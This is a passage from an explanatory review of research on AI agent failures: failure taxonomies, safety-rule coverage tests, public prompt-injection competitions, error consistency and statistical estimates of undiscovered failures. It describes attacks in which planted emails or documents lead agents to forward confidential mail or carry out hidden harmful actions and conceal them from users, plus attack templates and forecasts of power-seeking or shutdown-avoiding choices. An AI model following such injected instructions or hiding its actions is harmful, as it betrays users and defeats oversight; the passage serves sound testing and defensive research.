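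The cluster names hide further similarities. To avoid giving every cluster the same vague name, the researchers banned words such as "verify" and "communicate". One cluster about mazes was named for failing to confirm the layout of the walls, and one about secret codes was named for assuming mappings were correct without checking. Both could be cases of acting on something unconfirmed.

Sun and colleagues then looked past the topics and sorted the 16 clusters into four mistakes:

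- claiming something that neither half of the puzzle supports
- not asking the partner for missing facts
- not combining the two halves before choosing an answer
- accepting the partner's answer without working it out again

About two thirds of the failed attempts contained at least two of these mistakes, and 12.8% contained none. To test whether the mistakes caused the failures, the researchers added four sentences of rules to the models' instructions, with one rule against each mistake. On average, the rules recovered 38.3% of the performance the models had lost by working in pairs, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Performance improved in all three families.

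The same rules helped with mazes and with seating plans, so some of the failures must have had something in common that the 16 clusters did not show. More than half of the loss remained, though. The most important rule also seemed to differ between families, although the margins of error for single families were wide.

### Failed tasks and unsafe acts

Most of these studies classify failures to complete a task, which is different from doing harm. An agent that can't find a flight has failed without hurting anyone. The invoice agent that used the wrong link might report that it had paid, and a test that only checked for a payment would record a success, so researchers who collect failed tasks would miss that run.

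Safety is a small part of even the lists that mention it. One of the six kinds of failure in *Aegis* is breaking a rule, but this includes refusing to do something allowed as well as doing something forbidden. Unsafe code execution accounts for 64 of the 1,593 failures in Li and colleagues' data. Only two of the 27 papers that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed were primarily about safety or security.

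Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, listed harmful agent failures in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025). The list separates security failures, such as an attacker taking control of an agent, from safety failures, such as harm to the agent's users. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make more likely or more serious. In the main example, an attacker's email plants an instruction in an email assistant's memory, and the assistant later forwards confidential messages to the attacker.

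This example fits the argument for shared causes well. Once the instruction is in the memory, it can affect how the agent handles any later email, and a check on what enters the memory could prevent all of those failures. But the team drew on its own attacks and the experience of other specialists to compile the list of possible failures, so the list does not show how often each failure occurs or how many kinds are missing.

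Missing a rare kind of failure can also do more harm for an agent than in a debate between models. A kind that occurs in one run in 3,211 barely changes the share of questions that a team of models answers correctly. But if an agent made 3,000 payments a day and sent money to a fraudster at the same rate, the company would lose a payment almost every day.

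## Do known failures predict the ones not yet found?

If a few mechanisms cause most failures, repairing the known cases should also prevent many that nobody has found yet. Checking a repaired agent in untried situations is a harder test of this idea than sorting known failures into a few kinds, because researchers can always find categories that fit the failures they have already seen.

The benefit of repairs depends on how many mechanisms cause failures, as it did for the two cars, one with a single hazard and the other with 10,000. If all mechanisms are equally common, removing those behind 50 known failures would eliminate nearly all failures in an agent with ten mechanisms, but an agent with 1,000 would still fail about 95% as often as before.

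### From known failures to rules

The safety rules that Chen and colleagues drew from three benchmarks allow something close to this test. With a program called SafeAudit, Chen and colleagues checked how well those rules protect an agent in new cases. The program handles one environment at a time, such as an email assistant with its tools:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of the tools and lists 25 workflows in which a plausible mistake could do harm. A workflow is a chain of tool calls, usually three to five. For each one, the model names the step that produces misleading information and the later step that relies on it.
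2. The model turns each workflow into 20 test cases with different users, companies and ways of delegating. Some users are in a hurry, and others tell the agent not to check back with them. This gives 500 tests.
3. Separately, a language model writes one rule for every failure in the benchmark. A program picks the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, then the rule that makes the most of the remaining ones safe, and so on. People remove duplicates.
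4. The agent attempts the 500 tests with the first rule in its instructions. Tests that the judge labels safe drop out. The agent repeats the others with the next rule until there are no rules left.

The result is the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = (tests still unsafe after the last rule) / (all generated tests).

Chen and colleagues first tested three older models in 12 environments. With GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered rate ranged from 12.8% in an environment of fraud and cybercrime requests to 78.0% in one with web utilities. They compared SafeAudit with a language model that wrote tests directly, without listing workflows, and with an adapted version of SIRAJ, the tool that starts from a list of risks. SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of the 36 comparisons. The next table shows its results with five stronger models.

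| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.8% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 45.0% |
| Health | 13.4% | 17.6% | 33.4% | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Travel | 8.0% | 26.8% | 25.6% | 21.2% | 46.4% |
| Social media | 7.6% | 22.8% | 20.4% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Banking | 6.6% | 10.8% | 19.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |

The rate Chen and colleagues report is a share of the generated tests, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns. GPT-5's rate also stayed below 20% in every environment.

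A more serious problem is that a test also counts as covered if the agent would have handled it safely without any rule. GPT-5 still failed 9.8% of the email tests after the last rule, but Chen and colleagues do not report its failure rate without rules. If that rate was 12%, the rules prevented less than a fifth of its failures, which would be evidence against the failures sharing a few mechanisms. If it was 60%, the rules prevented more than four fifths, which would be good evidence that they do.

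A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good protection, because an agent that gets stuck before it makes a payment can't pay the wrong person. Among the older models, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19%, compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 45% for GPT-4o-mini. It was also the least capable of the three, completing 56% to 72% of harmless tasks while the others completed 80% to 92%.

The instructions for generating the tests also raise the rate, because the language model is instructed to discard any pattern that a simple rule would block. This is sensible for finding gaps in a benchmark, but it makes the 500 tests an unrepresentative sample of an agent's remaining failures.

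### Can the judge tell the difference?

The judge's reported accuracy is 91.5%, so it is wrong in 8.5% of cases. If it always makes the same mistake on the same case and errs equally often on safe and unsafe runs, even a perfectly safe agent would get an uncovered rate of 8.5%. GPT-5's rate was lower than that in three of the five environments, and its highest rate, 13.4%, would correspond to a real failure rate of about 6%. Qwen3-32B's rates of 27.8% to 46.4% would correspond to real failure rates of about 23% to 46%, so judge errors can't explain the difference between the two models.

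The calculation changes if the judge's mistakes are independent each time. A safe test would then stay in the count only if the judge raised a false alarm after every rule, which would almost never happen, while a real failure would drop out after a single wrong verdict. With the 12 rules for the email environment, only about a third of real failures would remain (0.915¹²), and the true rate would be almost three times the reported one. The judge's mistakes probably fall between these extremes, so the figures for GPT-5 could be too high or too low. Chen and colleagues repeated some experiments with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but only with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

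### A rate that levels off

In two environments, Chen and colleagues also calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 tests from a pool of 1,000. The rate rose and then levelled off. They interpret this as the tests gradually covering more of the unsafe space.

The curve can't show whether the agent has failures the program can't find, because the rate compares the program's tests only with each other. If an agent has 1,000 failure mechanisms and the program can write tests for only 20 of them, the program's uncovered rate will settle at the share of its tests that resist the rules, perhaps 56%. The curve would look the same if the agent had only those 20 mechanisms. A program that wrote one resistant test a hundred times, with small changes in wording, would have a rate of 100%.

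The number of different mechanisms found would be more informative. Chen and colleagues took a step toward counting them by having a language model classify every surviving failure. The model sorted failures by mechanism, using their five labels, such as ambiguity and over-trust, and by the stage at which they occurred (fetching information, matching it to a tool's inputs, choosing the action or checking the result). It also named the detail that separates the right action from the wrong one, such as a person's role. In most environments, more than half of the surviving failures were new by this classification.

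However, a new detail was enough for a failure to count as new. If the benchmark contained a mix-up between two people with different roles, a mix-up between two companies in different countries would count as new, even if it had the same mechanism and happened at the same stage. Anyone who thinks failures come from a few mechanisms would call this an old mechanism in a new situation. Chen and colleagues do not say how many of the new failures had a new mechanism.

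### A weak rule or a new mechanism

A failure that still occurs with all the rules in place may not have a new cause either, because the rules are sentences in the agent's instructions and an agent can ignore them. GPT-5 often did so in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

A rule can also be too narrow. A rule that makes the agent confirm the address when two contacts share a name would not stop it from paying the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers, even if both mistakes have the same cause.

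Differences between models are another reason for doubt. In the email environment, the uncovered rate was 45.0% for Qwen3-32B and 9.8% for GPT-5. In many tests, one model must therefore have had an "uncovered" failure where the other acted safely. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 is better at applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. If so, the rate partly measures how well a model follows rules, not just whether the benchmark contained the relevant mechanism.

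The paper isn't entirely clear about how the rules were combined. Its text describes adding them to the instructions one after another, but its pseudocode tries each one alone. If each rule was tried alone, a failure that takes two rules to prevent would count as uncovered even if the benchmark had supplied both. Changing the order of the rules changed the uncovered rate, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 percentage points. The order would make no difference if each rule were tried alone and the agent always behaved the same way.

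Enforcing the rules in code would make the experiment easier to interpret. If a payment tool rejects every payment that breaks a rule, any wrong payment that gets through must be one the rules don't cover. Chen and colleagues mention such checks as future work.

### When people do the searching

Public attack competitions, in which people rather than programs do the searching, provide much more data on whether one failure predicts others. In the spring of 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), all 22 models failed in all 44 scenarios.

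The researchers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. For most models, 10 to 100 attacks per scenario were enough to cause a failure in nearly every scenario. One attack, in which participants only had to replace the harmful request, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. These results support the idea of shared mechanisms, since attacks found on some models in some scenarios predicted failures in other models and scenarios.

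In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported on a successor in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Participants could no longer talk to the agent and controlled only part of something it would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and then give the user a final answer that did not reveal it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of its summary.

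| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

In 2026, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Participants had more information than attackers normally would, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause.

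### Few templates and a straight line

The 2026 competition offers support for both sides of the argument. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of successful attacks that differed by only a few words or a sentence and worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group, which presented the agent with a fictional setting, contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios on nine models. The researchers infer that the models share weaknesses, perhaps because of how developers train them to follow instructions.

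But successes also grew almost in proportion to attempts for every model. If the participants had been using up a small number of weaknesses, one might expect that growth to slow.

The two findings are compatible because of how the researchers counted successes. They removed a success only if its text exactly matched an earlier one for the same model and scenario, so a working attack with a single word changed counted as a new success if it still worked. Nobody repaired the models during the competition, so a weakness that worked in the first week still worked in the last. If attackers exploit one weakness in 3% of their attempts, they will get about 30 successes per 1,000 attempts for as long as they continue. A hundred weaknesses with the same combined rate would produce the same straight line.

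Some of the curves became steeper for a while. For two models, this happened when participants discovered a family of attacks that worked widely, which suggests that they reused those attacks, as the prize money would encourage them to do.

The evidence for a few mechanisms is still weaker than the 21 scenarios suggest. The five families contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the 2,679 that the researchers selected for further tests and just over 1% of all successful attacks. Other attacks may exploit the same weaknesses in different words, but the method would not detect that. Four of the five families also each came from a single participant, so similar attacks often have the same author. With other participants, the researchers might have found other families.

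Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy imitated the model's own reasoning. This was already one of the common strategies in 2025, so knowing the old attacks would have helped someone predict the new ones. But it worked in only 4.3% of the attempts that used it, compared with 3.2% of all attempts, so knowing the strategy evidently does little to help predict whether a particular attack will work. The most successful strategies also mostly differed between coding agents, agents with other tools and agents that control a computer screen.

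To find out whether there are only a few weaknesses, someone would have to fix each one as soon as a participant finds it. If the participants' success rate then fell quickly, a few mechanisms would explain most of the agent's failures. If it fell slowly, either there would be many mechanisms or the fixes would be too narrow.

### From one model to another

A developer might hope to learn about a new model from an old one's failures. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 selected attacks on all 13 models and on two that had not been included before. The results depended strongly on which model each attack had first worked on.

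| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on the most resistant model usually worked on the others too, but the reverse was rarely true. This limits the savings from searching on a cheap, vulnerable model first, because the search will find plenty of failures but few or none that also affect the resistant model.

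Dziemian and colleagues suggest attacks that succeed on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. That may be right, but selection is a simpler explanation. An attack that gets past a resistant model has passed a harder test, so it is likely to be strong against any model. The top row is also based on only 44 attacks. And participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which makes attacks look more transferable.

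Of all the selected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models that participants had not attacked. Known failures therefore predicted some of that model's failures, but most of the attacks did not transfer to it.

### Failures that do not repeat

Dziemian and colleagues evaluated each attack only once during the competition. When they repeated successful attacks on the same model, some no longer worked. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again.

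Another objection to the idea of a few mechanisms is that some failures may have no cause in the situation, and the agent simply makes an unlucky choice. Suppose testers run the agent once in each of 10,000 situations. They will see 100 failures if 100 of the situations always make it fail, and about the same number if it has a 1% chance of failing in every situation.

Repeating the failed tests distinguishes the two cases. In the first, all 100 fail again, while in the second only about one does. More generally, if the agent fails in situation i with probability fᵢ, the chance that an observed failure occurs again in a second run is

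R = Σ fᵢ² / Σ fᵢ.

By this measure, an attack's success depended at least partly on its text. Only 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but an attack that had succeeded once worked again at least half the time. If the text had made no difference, repeat attempts would also have succeeded about 0.5% of the time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied ordinary errors in a similar way. They split a model's error into two parts:

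error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The share of error due to variance is called the "error-incoherence". When a run can only pass or fail, a failure probability of f gives an error of f, a squared bias of f² and a variance of f(1 − f). The error-incoherence of a set of tasks is then exactly 1 − R, the chance that a failure does not repeat.

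This share, the error-incoherence, is unrelated to how often the model fails. A model that fails in 10% of runs on every task has an error-incoherence of 90%. If it instead always fails on one task in ten and never on the others, its overall failure rate is the same, but its error-incoherence is zero.

Hägele and colleagues ran four models or model families from 2025 at least 30 times per task. The tasks included science questions, multiple-choice questions about AI risk, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs software and automated tests check the result. Errors were less consistent on tasks that needed more reasoning or more actions. On the same coding task, long runs had less consistent errors than short runs, although their average scores were similar. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally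 consistent or less so.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the effect of reasoning length. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one, so the inconsistency might come from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to a claim about how models work, but it matters less to testers, who want to know whether a failure will repeat rather than why.

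Other critics objected to the word "incoherence" and to the conclusions about future AI. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed they had overstated some implications. They said they had measured only how consistent errors are across repeated runs. The experiments also involved wrong answers and faulty code, so they don't show how often a harmful act would repeat.

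Two other studies looked at the actions agents take. One, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), gave agents the same task several times. They mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency of 0.87 out of 1. The inputs they gave those tools were less consistent, averaging 0.69. An invoice agent, for example, might call the payment tool every time but not always with the same account number.

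Consistent behaviour isn't always correct, though. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models, and all four models varied on identical inputs. In 61 cases, a model acted consistently on a hard task, and in 52 of these its answer was marked wrong. The paper treats about 70% of the wrong answers as real errors. Some failures therefore repeat, as they would if they had a stable cause.

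### What random failure means for a search

If an agent were equally likely to fail in every situation, a search over situations would be useless. Running it 10,000 times with one mailbox would reveal as much as running it once with each of 10,000 mailboxes. With real agents, some situations seem to make failure much more likely without making it certain.

Randomness can also make a repair look better than it is, because a safe run after the repair may be luck. SafeAudit has this problem because it drops a test after one safe run. If an agent fails a test in 80% of runs and tries it once with each of 12 useless rules, there is a 93% chance that at least one run will be safe and the test will count as covered.

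But random errors are in some ways easier to correct. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They warn that an agent often can't repeat an action, because some actions, such as payments, are hard to undo. But it can repeat the decision before it pays. Suppose the invoice agent chooses a fraudster's link in 9% of runs, independently each time. If it pays only when three choices agree, it will pay the fraudster in about 0.07% of runs. Repeating the choice doesn't help if the agent always picks the fraudster's link in this mailbox.

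Testers can save runs by trying every situation once and repeating only those in which the agent fails. If the agent fails in 100 of 10,000 situations and testers repeat each of those 20 times, this takes 12,000 runs, compared with 200,000 for running every situation 20 times. This works well for situations in which the agent usually fails. But if the agent fails in only 5% of runs of a situation, there is a 95% chance that it will pass the first run and the testers will never repeat that situation.

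## Can the risk that a search has missed be estimated?

Testers always stop before they have found everything, so they want to know how often an agent will fail in a way that no test has shown. Even without identifying those failures, they can try to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds of event that have not yet appeared in a sample. If an agent has three undiscovered kinds of failure, with probabilities of 0.06%, 0.04% and 0.02% per run, the missing mass is 0.12%.

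### Kinds seen exactly once

The standard estimate is named after Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking the Enigma codes in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good. It is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them.

Suppose testers sample 10,000 runs at random from the invoice agent's ordinary work and sort them by what went wrong, if anything did. Some kinds of failure appear dozens of times, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The estimate is 12/10,000, so the next run has about a 0.12% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

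This works because any one of the 10,000 runs can be treated as if it came after the other 9,999. It would then have shown a new kind only if no other run was of the same kind, which is true of exactly 12 runs. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the average value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the average missing mass after n runs, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The testers don't need to know how many kinds exist or to choose a frequency in advance, as the 3/p calculation for driving categories requires.

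The estimate is rough when few kinds appear exactly once. A count of 12 typically varies by three or four from one sample to the next, so the testers should treat the result as roughly 0.08% to 0.16%. A count of zero is worse because it gives an estimate of zero, even though a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 runs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) therefore replaces a count of zero with one.

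Pitre and colleagues could have added such an estimate to their curve of failure labels. Only one label occurred exactly once in their 3,211 failed debates, which suggests a chance of about 0.03% that the next failed debate would need a new label. But they had told their labelling model not to keep tiny one-off labels, and the method depends on counting labels that occur only once.

### Software testing as a survey of species

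Ecologists have the same problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzers, which are programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and record which ones make it crash. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species could be defined by the path it takes through the program's code and whether it causes a crash.

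In one example, a fuzzer tested a widely used program library for reading JPEG images. The number of paths not yet found can be estimated from f₁ and from f₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice:

undiscovered kinds ≈ f₁² / (2f₂).

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
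| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |
| Estimated share found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Without these estimates, someone watching the fuzzer would see only the number of paths found and the time since the last new one. That time is a poor guide to progress, because it was 18 minutes when the fuzzer had run for half a day but 31 seconds when it had run for a full day and was nearly finished.

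The fuzzer ran for a week and found 5,392 paths. The estimate of the total made after 12 hours was therefore probably too high, and the one made after 24 hours was too low by at least 190.

The search found no crash in that week. Any input that crashes the program must therefore belong to a kind that has not appeared yet, so the chance of a crash on the next input is no larger than the missing mass. Testers could apply this argument to agents by sorting runs by the sequence of tools the agent used. If none of the runs was unsafe, the estimated missing mass would be an approximate upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run.

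Böhme then tested six programs, running each ten times for 100 hours. The estimated total came within 10% of the reference value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. However, the reference value was the figure reached after 100 hours, which could also be too low. For the program libxml2, the estimated total after 48 hours was roughly 9,900 paths, but the fuzzer had found 10,846 on average after 800 hours. Böhme attributes the error to many rare paths with very different probabilities. An agent that reads free text is probably more like libxml2 than like the programs that were easy to estimate.

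### When the search learns from its results

Good-Turing estimation assumes that every sample is an independent draw from the same distribution. Most fuzzers violate this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it, so later inputs depend on what it has already found. SIRAJ similarly rewrites a test for an agent based on what the agent did in earlier attempts.

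Ecologists also search more thoroughly around a find. They can correct for this afterwards with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to individuals that the search was more likely to pick, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. Software testers had no equivalent at the time, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz presented one in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2021. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), they showed that earlier methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

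The correction that did best in their experiments keeps a separate record for each starting input. The program makes a Good-Turing estimate from each record and averages the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to choose that input next. The invented figures below show how much this can matter when a search starts from three emails and no kind of failure appears under more than one of them.

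| Starting email | Runs | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Second | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 10% |

If the program is equally likely to choose any of the three emails, the next run has about a 4.1% chance of showing a new kind. Pooling all the runs gives a lower estimate of 11/1,250, or 0.9%, because the many runs of the first email, which has stopped producing new kinds, outweigh the runs of the third, which is still producing them.

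A search can also raise the estimate. SIRAJ writes each test to differ from the earlier ones. Its 30 tests contained 28.4 different tool sequences on average, so at least 26.8 occurred only once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be 89% or more. This estimate reflects how well SIRAJ avoids repeating itself, not how often users will see the agent do something new.

Even a perfect correction would not solve that problem, because it would give only the chance that the *search program's* next test shows a new kind. To estimate what users will meet, testers need a separate random sample of ordinary use.

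It is also unclear whether the effect of feedback disappears if the search runs long enough. Böhme expected it to fade as discoveries become rarer. Some researchers have since proposed waiting until the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. From then on, the number seen once should be at least as large as the number still missing, but the proof covers only the case in which all kinds are equally common. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this rule by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, and by using artificial programs in which the number of reachable parts is known. They note that the effect might also level off or grow again.

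### What counts as the same kind

The estimate also requires a fixed rule for deciding whether two runs are of the same kind. Böhme assumes that the same input always leads to the same kind of run, which isn't true of agents. For programs that behave randomly, he treats the random choices as part of the input. This would work for agents too, as long as every run is a new draw from ordinary use. Running an agent on one mailbox 20 times doesn't give testers 20 independent samples of the company's mailboxes.

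Labels are a harder problem. In Li and colleagues' study of GitHub failures, two annotators often chose different labels for the same failure, and a wrong label that appears only once looks like a rare kind. If a judge invents a unique label for one in 1,000 runs, it adds about ten false kinds to a sample of 10,000 runs. Ten of the invoice agent's 12 rare kinds could be such errors, in which case the estimate should have been 0.02%. Moving every one-off failure into "other" to tidy the list would instead reduce the estimate to zero.

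One run can also show several new kinds at once. An agent may delete the wrong folder, then fail to find a file, and then tell the user that the job is done. If all three labels are new, that run raises f₁ by three. When this can happen, f₁/n estimates the average number of new labels per run, which can be larger than 1. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the 100th input reaches a long section of code for the first time, which raises the number of code sections seen once from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21.

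The new estimate instead uses the number of *inputs* that reached at least one section no other input reached. In the example this is 3 out of 100, or 3%. In tests on eight real programs, the new estimate's median error was about one fifth of the old one's.

The researchers also checked both estimates against actual bugs in four programs. The new estimate's average error was 39 to 348 times the true probability of finding another bug, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the old one. Both estimates were far too high because most new behaviour isn't a bug. For an agent, the missing mass of *all* behaviour may likewise be a cautious upper limit but a poor estimate of the danger.

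### Kinds seen too rarely

Seeing an agent handle a kind of situation once is weak evidence that it can handle it reliably. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count rarely seen states as well as unseen ones. They choose a threshold τ and add up the probabilities of all states with fewer than τ examples in a sample of n:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x) · 1{Nₙ(x) < τ}.

Here P(x) is the probability of state x in use and Nₙ(x) is the number of examples of x. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. With τ = 5, it also includes states that have appeared one to four times.

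Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as climbing stairs, and on records of 275 hospital admissions, but not on agents. In both datasets, about 95% of the probability belonged to states with fewer than five examples. They conclude that such blind spots are a general feature of machine learning.

That conclusion is too strong, because the figure, like any coverage figure, depends on how finely the states are divided. For the hospital data, the states were diagnosis codes cut to four characters. The result means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a code shared by at most three other admissions. For the sensors, the 95% came from an especially fine division by tilt and intensity of movement. The results also use observed frequencies instead of Good-Turing estimates, although the paper presents its method as a Good-Turing framework.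 Unseen states therefore count as having zero probability, and a threshold of τ = 1 would always give a result of zero.

A large blind spot also isn't the same as a high failure rate. For an agent, the overall rate would be

failure rate = (1 − B) × rate in well-tested states + B × rate in the others.

If 20% of ordinary use lies in poorly tested states and the agent fails in 0.1% of runs elsewhere, its overall failure rate could be from 0.08% to 20.08%. Testing those states more would narrow the range, so the measure is most useful for deciding where to test next.

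### From 1,000 requests to 100,000

A small test may never show a behaviour that developers already worry about. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely such a behaviour is to appear when the model answers many more requests. They use each request's "elicitation probability", the share of the model's possible answers that show the behaviour. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in a single run, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

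The forecast works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where "share" is the fraction of requests with at least that score.
4. For n requests in real use, set the share to 1/n. This gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

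(The paper's formula for ψ(n) has −b where its own equation for the line gives +b.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes the Gumbel type.

In practice, the exponent of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the most dangerous request has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the factor is 4/6. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, for 100,000.

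Most of the experiments concerned requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

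The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

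Jones and colleagues also tried the method on choices that matter more for agents, such as whether to seek power or avoid shutdown. They asked a model multiple-choice questions under many different standing instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points where no instruction in the test set made the bad choice more likely than not. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

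A low maximum elicitation probability doesn't make a system safe either. If each of 100,000 requests has a probability of only 0.001%, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer will show the behaviour. The researchers forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 requests. They did not check any forecasts for millions or billions of requests, where forecasts would be most useful.

All the forecasts assume that requests in real use come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who learn from their failures would violate this assumption. The method also covers only behaviours that somebody has already named, so developers can't use it to anticipate kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

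### Making a rare action common

An agent's random choices can cause a rare failure even if the situation never changes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens for one fixed input. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to produce a single event with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

Their method is a form of importance sampling, which the driving simulations also used. The testers make a copy of the model, which users never deal with, and change its weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that the rare event becomes much more common. They then sample from the altered copy and weight each output y by p(y)/q(y) to correct for the change, where p(y) is the probability that the original model produces y and q(y) is the probability that the altered copy does.

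The correction can become very uneven because the differences multiply across tokens. If the copy is 20% more likely than the original to produce each of 50 tokens, the whole output becomes about 9,100 times as common. If it is 20% less likely each time, the output becomes about 70,000 times rarer, and a single sample of it could outweigh all the other samples. The copy therefore has to make the event more common in all the important ways it can happen, and by similar amounts.

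To achieve this, the program trains the copy to make the event more likely, using a signal that also rewards partial progress. A second training term penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. The program adjusts the strength of this penalty according to how evenly the weights p(y)/q(y) are spread over the samples.

The researchers tried the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events that depend on whether particular tokens appear, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. For GPT-2 and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, each estimate needed only 128 samples after training. The error bound that held for 95% of repeated estimates averaged 1.2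 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

That is impressive for 128 samples, but whether a token appears is much easier to define than whether an agent has betrayed its user. Yang and colleagues had to use simple events so that they could know the right answers. The method also needs access to the model's weights, a precise definition of the event and a useful training signal. If the altered copy misses one of the ways the event can happen, the estimate will be too low, as it was for the simulated pendulum that a search pushed in only one direction.

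### What a company could claim

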